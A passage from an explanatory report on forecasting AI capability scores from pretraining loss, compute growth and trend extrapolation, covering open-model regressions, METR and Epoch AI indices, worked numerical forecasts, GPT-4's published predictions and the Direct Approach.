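Benchmark scores also depend on how much the tester spends. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 on the ECI, while the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant, which is meant for quick replies, scores 143.6. The 15-point gap between the standard and Instant versions is about what the frontier gains in a year. A forecast of a capability score should therefore state the assumed spending per question.

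### Open models at a fixed loss

Ivanov made the most direct estimate of how fast models improve without any help from a lower loss. He used all the open-weight reasoning models that had an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. That left 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss in a way that doesn't depend on the tokenizer and fitted

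ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

Here c is the number of points gained per year by models with the same loss, estimated at 6.9 (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90).

For comparison, Ivanov applied Epoch AI's method for measuring the frontier to open reasoning models alone, and found that their best score rose by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Simple changes to the method barely changed this figure. Restricting the sample to one developer could change it more, but 52% always stayed within the error bars.

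Ivanov concludes that, if the result carries over to closed models, capping the loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress. He does not attribute the 6.9 points to reinforcement learning alone, and forecasters shouldn't either, because the release date stands in for everything that improved over those 18 months. That includes longer reasoning, better examples in post-training and any improvement in the base models that the loss on his texts didn't reflect.

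### Whether the rate carries over to closed models

Ivanov is unsure that the 52% applies to the leading closed models, and there are reasons why their figure could be higher or lower. Open developers can train on the answers of stronger models, which may raise their own models' scores without lowering the loss of the base models. The company with the strongest model can't do this, but the leading companies can afford much more reinforcement learning.

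The published losses allow a rough check, using pairs of closed models whose losses were nearly the same:

| Earlier and later model | Time between releases | ECI gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 | 11 months | 18.3 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | 8 months | 11.8 | 17 |
| o1 to o3 | 4 months | 4.4 | 13 |
| o1 to GPT-5.2 | 12 months | 10.6 | 11 |

The top two rows include the move from ordinary to reasoning models, which Ivanov's sample leaves out. The row for o1 and o3 covers too short a period to give a reliable rate. The best comparison is between o1 and GPT-5.2, both reasoning models released almost exactly a year apart. Each score is uncertain by about 2 points, so the rate of 11 points a year is probably above Ivanov's 6.9, though it could be close to the top of his range. The 11-point rate is about three quarters of the 14 points a year that Epoch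 AI gives for the whole frontier since reasoning models appeared.

OpenAI's year of flat losses was fairly close to what a cap would produce, and the company still progressed at well over half the frontier's pace. It might not be able to do so again, because reinforcement learning was new in 2025 and probably still used little compute compared with pretraining, so the easiest gains may be gone. But a real cap would give every company a stronger reason to look for gains elsewhere. Kaplan expects companies under such a limit to apply very intensive reinforcement learning to smaller base models, or even to move next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the measured loss would not reflect it. It is therefore more cautious to assume that three quarters of progress would continue under a cap than to assume half would, but the three-quarters figure comes from one company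 in one year.

### Why the capability indices did not bend in 2026

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's main models rose by 11 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.2 and by about 13.5 points a year from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, which is only about a quarter faster.

On December 5, 2026, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, published a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarizes. They think models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how effectively they use many output tokens to solve a problem. Both tests let models write as much as they need, so a model can score higher by improving at either ability. According to METR, the balance between the two abilities has varied among OpenAI's models over time.

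Suppose, hypothetically, that better use of tokens added 12 points to the index in 2025 and better prediction from pretraining added 2, and that in 2026 they added 5 and 9. The index would rise in a straight line, by 14 points each year, even though pretraining's contribution more than quadrupled.

OpenAI found that its models could do more tasks without writing out their reasoning as their loss fell, according to 机器之心, which cites Kaplan's article. This result fits METR's explanation. If that explanation is right, the trend in scores on a test that forbids written reasoning should change in early 2026 much as the trend in loss did.

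The explanation requires a coincidence in which progress in using tokens slowed at about the time that pretraining sped up. This could have happened if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from work on token use to pretraining, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did. METR describes notes like this one as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports, and the note doesn't necessarily represent the views of the whole organization.

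GPT-4.5 scored 10 AECI points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 nats lower. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 nats from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points by itself, but the actual gain from all causes was 27. A nat may have been worth fewer points in 2026 than the older pair suggests, GPT-4.5's lead may have come largely from nine months of better post-training, or the loss on OpenAI's code may exaggerate how much its base models improved. Any of these would make the missing bend in the indices less surprising, with or without METR's explanation.

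### When the capability trends did bend

Growth in the capability indices had sped up earlier, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI connects both changes to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

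April is an odd date for this, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September. An April 2026 analysis by Epoch AI suggests why. It compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier data and predicting later results. On three of its four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a set of mathematics tests), two straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast. A single bent line can't jump, so it has to steepen before the jump, which may have made the estimated date too early.

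The agreement between these measures is weaker evidence than it looks. All three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Lewis also warns that the ECI and the time horizon could agree because they share a measurement error.

The industry-wide trend also hides differences between companies. In a late-2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate that year, but its rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's rate of progress therefore doubled once, and the frontier did not speed up fourfold. Many people credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suggests it may have come from large-scale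 reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's did earlier, when agents were too weak to be the cause.

Epoch AI's scores are compatible with a late doubling in the rate of improvement. Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until Fable 5 in June 2026. But the later rate depends heavily on Fable 5, which scored almost 5 points more than Claude Opus 4.8 had less than two weeks earlier. If the period ends with Opus 4.8, the later rate is only 16 points a year.

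dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, offers a third reading after redrawing METR's chart of Anthropic's AECI scores. It combines a substantial jump with the arrival of the Mythos models, a new and larger family, and a moderate acceleration afterward from using them inside the company. The slope after the jump would be 1.63 times the earlier one, and dprkay finds that this fits the data quite well.

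As with the break in OpenAI's loss, the forecast depends on what caused the acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right, a company that has already scaled up its reinforcement learning can't count on a second doubling from the same source. Anthropic's loss was also falling over this period, so its capability scores alone can't show how much of the acceleration came from pretraining.

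## Making and checking a forecast

Forecasting a test score from spending plans requires a growth rate for the inputs, an exponent for the loss, and a curve that converts loss into scores. The example below uses all three, with invented starting values, to show how much each assumption matters.

### A three-year forecast in numbers

A developer's newest model has a loss of 1.00 nats per token, of which 0.30 is reducible. It gets 20% of the answers right on a difficult test with no multiple-choice options. To predict how its successors will score, the developer makes four assumptions:

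- Physical training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020.
- Better algorithms and data double the efficiency of that compute every year, so effective compute grows tenfold.
- The reducible loss falls as effective compute to the power −0.155, which is Hoffmann's exponent.
- Every reduction of 0.1 nats multiplies the odds of a right answer by four.

The last assumption is a sigmoid, as steep as the one for the invented multiple-choice test earlier but without the allowance for guessing:

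score = 1 / (1 + e^(13.86 × (L − 0.90)))

Suppose that physical compute grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year, which is about what a constant budget would buy as chips improve. Without efficiency gains, the reducible loss would fall by 6% a year instead of 22%. With efficiency doubling every year, it would fall by 16% instead of 30%.

| Years from now | Reducible loss, compute grows 5× | Score | Reducible loss, compute grows 1.5× | Score |
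|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 20% | 0.300 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.210 | 47% | 0.253 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.147 | 68% | 0.213 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.103 | 79% | 0.180 | 57% |

The slowdown lowers the score by 22 points by the third year. Every level of performance takes 2.1 times as long to reach, because effective compute grows threefold a year instead of tenfold and ln 10 / ln 3 is 2.1. A real slowdown would probably lower the score more, since developers also need compute to find better algorithms. If efficiency also grew only 1.5-fold a year, the score after three years would be 48%.

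### Which link adds the most uncertainty

The next table starts again from fivefold growth in compute and changes one assumption at a time. The central forecast is a score of 79%, which puts the odds of a right answer at 15 times today's.

| Assumption | Range tried | Score after three years | Increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in physical compute | 2.5 to 6 times a year | 69% to 81% | 9 to 17 times |
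| Growth in efficiency | 1.5 to 3 times a year | 76% to 83% | 13 to 20 times |
| Exponent and floor | 0.178 and 0.74, to 0.10 and 0.54 | 76% to 86% | 13 to 25 times |
| Steepness of the sigmoid | 0.1 nats multiplies the odds by 2 to 8 | 50% to 94% | 4 to 60 times |
| Gains outside pretraining | None, to as much as the loss provides | 79% to 98% | 15 to 240 times |

Odds are better than scores for comparing the rows because odds have no ceiling at 100%. The exponent and the floor change together because they must match the rate at which the developer sees its loss falling now. A lower exponent can match that rate only if more of the loss is reducible, which means a lower floor.

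Of the first four assumptions, the steepness of the sigmoid matters most. If the four ranges are independent, it accounts for nearly nine tenths of the combined variance in the log odds. Varying it across its range moves the score by 44 points, twice as much as the slowdown in compute does. That range is reasonable, since Bhagia and colleagues found a nearly fivefold difference in steepness between two tests of common sense.

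The effect on dates is even larger. The central forecast reaches a score of 75% after two and a half years. The forecast with the steepest sigmoid gets there in 1.4 years, and the one with the shallowest never does, because even a model with no reducible loss would score only 67%.

A developer can narrow this range by testing several of its own models trained on the same data and measuring the steepness, as long as the smaller models get some answers right. If only the latest model scores above zero on a new test, the developer can't measure the steepness or calculate it from the loss alone. For example, a loss of 0.68 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens is e^−0.68, or about 0.51. Lu treats this as predicting about half of all tokens correctly, but the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is right can be higher or lower.

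The last row covers gains that don't show up in the loss. Its upper end applies if post-training and longer reasoning raise the log odds as much as the falling loss does, which is roughly what Ivanov found for open models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The effect could be larger. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If that is true, a forecast of pretraining loss is little help in predicting when that will happen.

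### Three curves through the same measurements

The example took the shape of the loss curve for granted. Suppose instead that a developer has measured a loss of 3.00 at some level of compute and 2.40 at 100 times that level. A logarithm, a pure power law and a power law with a floor can all match both values, with C as the multiple of the starting compute:

L = 3 − 0.30 × log₁₀ C

L = 3 × C^−0.0485

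L = 1.5 + 1.5 × C^−0.111

| Compute (relative) | Logarithm | Power law | Power law with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 2.10 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| 10,000 | 1.80 | 1.92 | 2.04 |
| 100,000 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 1.92 |

Within the measured range, the three curves differ by at most 0.04 nats, or about 1.4%. Three tenfold steps beyond it, they differ by 0.42 nats. A good fit to the existing runs is therefore weak evidence for which curve to extend. Holding out the largest runs, as the Meta team did, is a better test, but it still checks the curves only up to the largest run.

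If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the predicted dates differ modestly for nearby targets but without limit for distant ones. Counting from the first row, the loss reaches 1.92 after 3.6 years under the logarithm, 4 years under the power law and 5 years with the floor. It reaches 1.50 after 5 years under the logarithm and 6.2 years under the power law, but never with the floor.

The floor is also the hardest part of the formula to check. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) points out that researchers must estimate it together with all the other constants, and warns that a formula with enough adjustable constants can fit almost any data. Adding a floor is still the safer choice for a long extrapolation, because the other two formulas eventually predict a loss that no model could reach.

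### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known success of this kind of forecast comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes two predictions the company made before GPT-4 had finished training.

One of OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 was its final loss on the company's own code, which had been kept out of the training data. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same methods, none with more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and reports that the fit predicted the final loss "with high accuracy". Most evidence wouldn't justify extrapolating across a 10,000-fold or greater increase in compute, but it helped that OpenAI controlled the training recipe and kept it the same at every size. An outsider who doesn't know the next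 model's recipe can't expect to do as well, and one published success doesn't show how often such forecasts fail.

The other prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. Here OpenAI used models with up to 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute and the formula

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^−k

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. For example, suppose that the left side is 2.0 for a model with a thousandth of the compute and that k is 0.15. The left side for the full model is then 0.71, so the typical pass rate rises from 14% to 49%. Krajewski and colleagues later used nearly the same formula for benchmark accuracy.

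OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

These omissions matter more than the miss. A pass rate near zero is difficult or impossible to estimate, so the method covers only problems that every model in the comparison solves at least once in a large number of attempts. It can predict that a model will become more reliable at problems smaller models occasionally solve, but not that it will solve a problem none of them has solved.

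A clear trend among small models can reverse in larger ones. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of by how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI gave this as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. OpenAI's published predictions also didn't cover the results that drew the most attention, such as GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%.

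### The Direct Approach

A forecaster interested in human-level work can try to avoid benchmarks. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a method that Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. It converts the reducible loss into the length of text an expert would need to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. The argument is that if a model can write whole scientific papers that experts can't distinguish from a good scientist's, it can do at least that part of a scientist's job.

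The calculation extends the ideal judge described earlier, who gains L − E nats of evidence from each token on average. Suppose the judge stops at 90% confidence, which means odds of 9 to 1. That takes ln 9, or 2.20 nats, in one direction or the other. Because the judge ends up on the wrong side a tenth of the time, the average net evidence is 0.8 × 2.20, or 1.76 nats. A human judge notices less, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the length by a "slowdown" factor s:

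tokens needed ≈ s × 1.76 / (L − E)

Colleagues at Epoch guessed the two unknowns, giving 15th to 85th percentile ranges of about 10 to 289 for the slowdown and about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length at which a model would transform the economy. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 53 and 21,000. At those values, a model would need a reducible loss of 0.0045 nats, which takes about 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP to reach with Hoffmann's constants, the ones the paper used. A run with the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4, divided optimally, would have a reducible loss of 0.079, and the same judge would need about 1,200 tokens.

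The estimate is extremely sensitive to the guesses. With an exponent of 0.155, requiring ten times as much text raises the compute needed nearly three-million-fold. If the two guesses are independent, their ranges alone put the 85th percentile of the estimate about 14 orders of magnitude above the 15th. Barnett and Besiroglu present their distribution as highly preliminary. They had to adjust it because it gave some probability to levels of compute that developers had already used without producing a transformative system.

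The forecast also depends on the scaling law's constants. Besiroglu's later correction of the Chinchilla fit lowers the central estimate by a factor of roughly 200, to about 3 × 10³². If effective compute grows tenfold a year, this makes the forecast date a little over two years earlier.

*Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* finds the approach elegant but objects to several of its assumptions:

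- A constant slowdown is implausible, because judges who knew how slowly they updated could correct for it. People also make mistakes, and may count a clue towards the wrong answer.
- The formula assumes that the judge stops almost exactly at the chosen confidence. A model that writes flawlessly but occasionally makes one glaring error would violate this.
- The mathematics treats language as a process whose long-run statistics are stable. Texts that contain new scientific discoveries may not fit that description.

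The fitted floor is the limit that one family of models would approach, and the true entropy of the text could be lower. If it were 0.05 nats lower, the ideal judge would always have at least that much evidence per token. The human judge could then identify even an infinitely large model of that family after about 1,900 tokens, and no amount of compute would raise that number to 21,000.

Barnett and Besiroglu call their result an upper bound because a model can be very good at a task without doing it as a person would. A Go program can beat every human player with moves that no human would choose. The bound doesn't measure how much sooner a model trained by reinforcement learning might become capable of the same work. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics in 2026, and their training compute was surely at least ten thousand times smaller than even the lower central estimate.

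Experiments could remove some of the uncertainty. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest measuring the slowdown by showing trained volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them for quick, well-calibrated verdicts. They also suggest applying the method to chess and Go, where researchers can compare its estimates with the compute that strong programs needed.

### Extending a trend instead

A forecaster can also ignore the inputs and extrapolate a capability index over time. This method requires no compute figures, loss floor or sigmoid, and it automatically includes gains from post-training. It assumes that whatever caused past progress will continue to produce progress at the same rate. A forecast from inputs assumes that the forecaster knows the important inputs and that the way inputs convert to loss, and loss to scores, stays fixed.

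The two methods therefore fail in different circumstances. If chip supplies run short, a forecast from inputs immediately shows slower progress, while a trend line gives no warning. If developers discover a new way to use the same base model, neither method predicts the effect, and only the trend line adjusts as new scores arrive.

Extending a trend also requires choosing a curve. Epoch AI compared eight, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, by their errors over the following six months. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best on most measures. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the comparison wasn't enough to determine the exact growth rate.

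The next table applies simple versions of both methods to what has happened since 2023. These are reconstructions made with hindsight, not published forecasts.

| Quantity | Method | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's loss, November 2026 | Inputs: GPT-4's loss, tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, floor of 0.50, Besiroglu's exponent | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| OpenAI's loss, November 2026 | Trend: the slope before February 2026 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
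| Best ECI score, August 2025 | Trend: 6 points a year from June 2024 | 137 | 150 |
| Best ECI score, June 2026 | Trend: line from o1-mini to GPT-5 | 162 | 162 |
| Best ECI score, June 2026 | Trend: line from o1 to GPT-5 | 160 | 162 |
| Longest time horizon, November 2026 | Trend: GPT-5's horizon, doubling every 7 months | 10 hours | About a working week |

The forecast from inputs predicted far too much improvement in the loss. A forecaster who then used a 2023 fit to convert loss to ability would have predicted too little ability at any given loss, because reasoning models didn't exist yet. The two errors would have partly cancelled.

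The loss trend failed in February 2026, at the bend in Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's fitted line. The index trend failed when reasoning models arrived. Straight lines worked well after that break, though the two in the table differ by nearly 3 points because one starts from o1-mini and the other from o1, released three months later. The table's 6 points a year is Epoch AI's rate for models without reasoning.

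Past results therefore support using trends to forecast a year or so ahead, as long as no new method arrives. They also support using the trend for the industry's frontier rather than any one company's, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores sped up at different times, as nostalgebraist observed. A line fitted to Anthropic's earlier models would have become inaccurate while the industry's line was still predicting well.

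Ivanov's equation gives a way to combine the methods because it predicts a model's score from both its loss and its release date. The best open reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year, with 6.9 points associated with time at a constant loss and about 6.4 with falling loss. In the worked example, slower growth in compute cuts the first year's drop in loss from 0.090 to 0.047 nats. Reducing the 6.4 points in the same proportion leaves 3.3, and adding back the 6.9 gives about 10 points a year. Extending the trend alone would still give 13.3, and a forecast from loss alone would give 3.3. The combined figure is probably too high for a real slowdown, since reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also need compute.

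### Predicting particular abilities

None of these methods predicted the abilities that made OpenAI's 2026 models remarkable. This supports Yudkowsky's remark, reported in Don't Worry About the Vase, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which of Pachocki's losses.

GPT-4's HumanEval forecast partly answers Yudkowsky's remark. OpenAI named an ability, extrapolated it from much smaller models and was mostly right. But it predicted pass rates from compute, not from loss, and only for problems that the smaller models could sometimes solve. Meta's forecast for Llama 3 did use loss, but for a test on which earlier models had already shown how accuracy rises as loss falls. Yudkowsky's remark still holds for abilities that no smaller model has shown.

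Kaplan's statement that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining doesn't contradict this, because general strength is easier to predict than the ability to settle an open problem in mathematics. Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki also acknowledges the difficulty, listing as one of the proposal's challenges that the measure is detached from evaluations people could act on.

Better tests are part of the remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues traced the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the incorrect answer choices, and they hope this explanation will help researchers design evaluations whose results change predictably with scale. The other part is to record predictions early enough. In 2023, OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various abilities before large training runs began. For Pachocki's expected range of 0.68 to 0.70, forecasters would publish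 a list of tasks, with a probability of success for each, before any model reached those losses.

Such a forecast should include the expected loss as well as the expected score. In the worked example, the developer expects a loss of 0.91 and a score of 47% after one year. If the loss is 0.91 but the score is 65%, the growth rates and the scaling law were accurate, and the developer needs to refit the sigmoid or allow for better post-training. If the score is 47% but the loss is 0.95, the forecast was wrong even though the score matches. The loss fell too slowly, and because the sigmoid gives a score of only 33% at that loss, something else must have raised the score.
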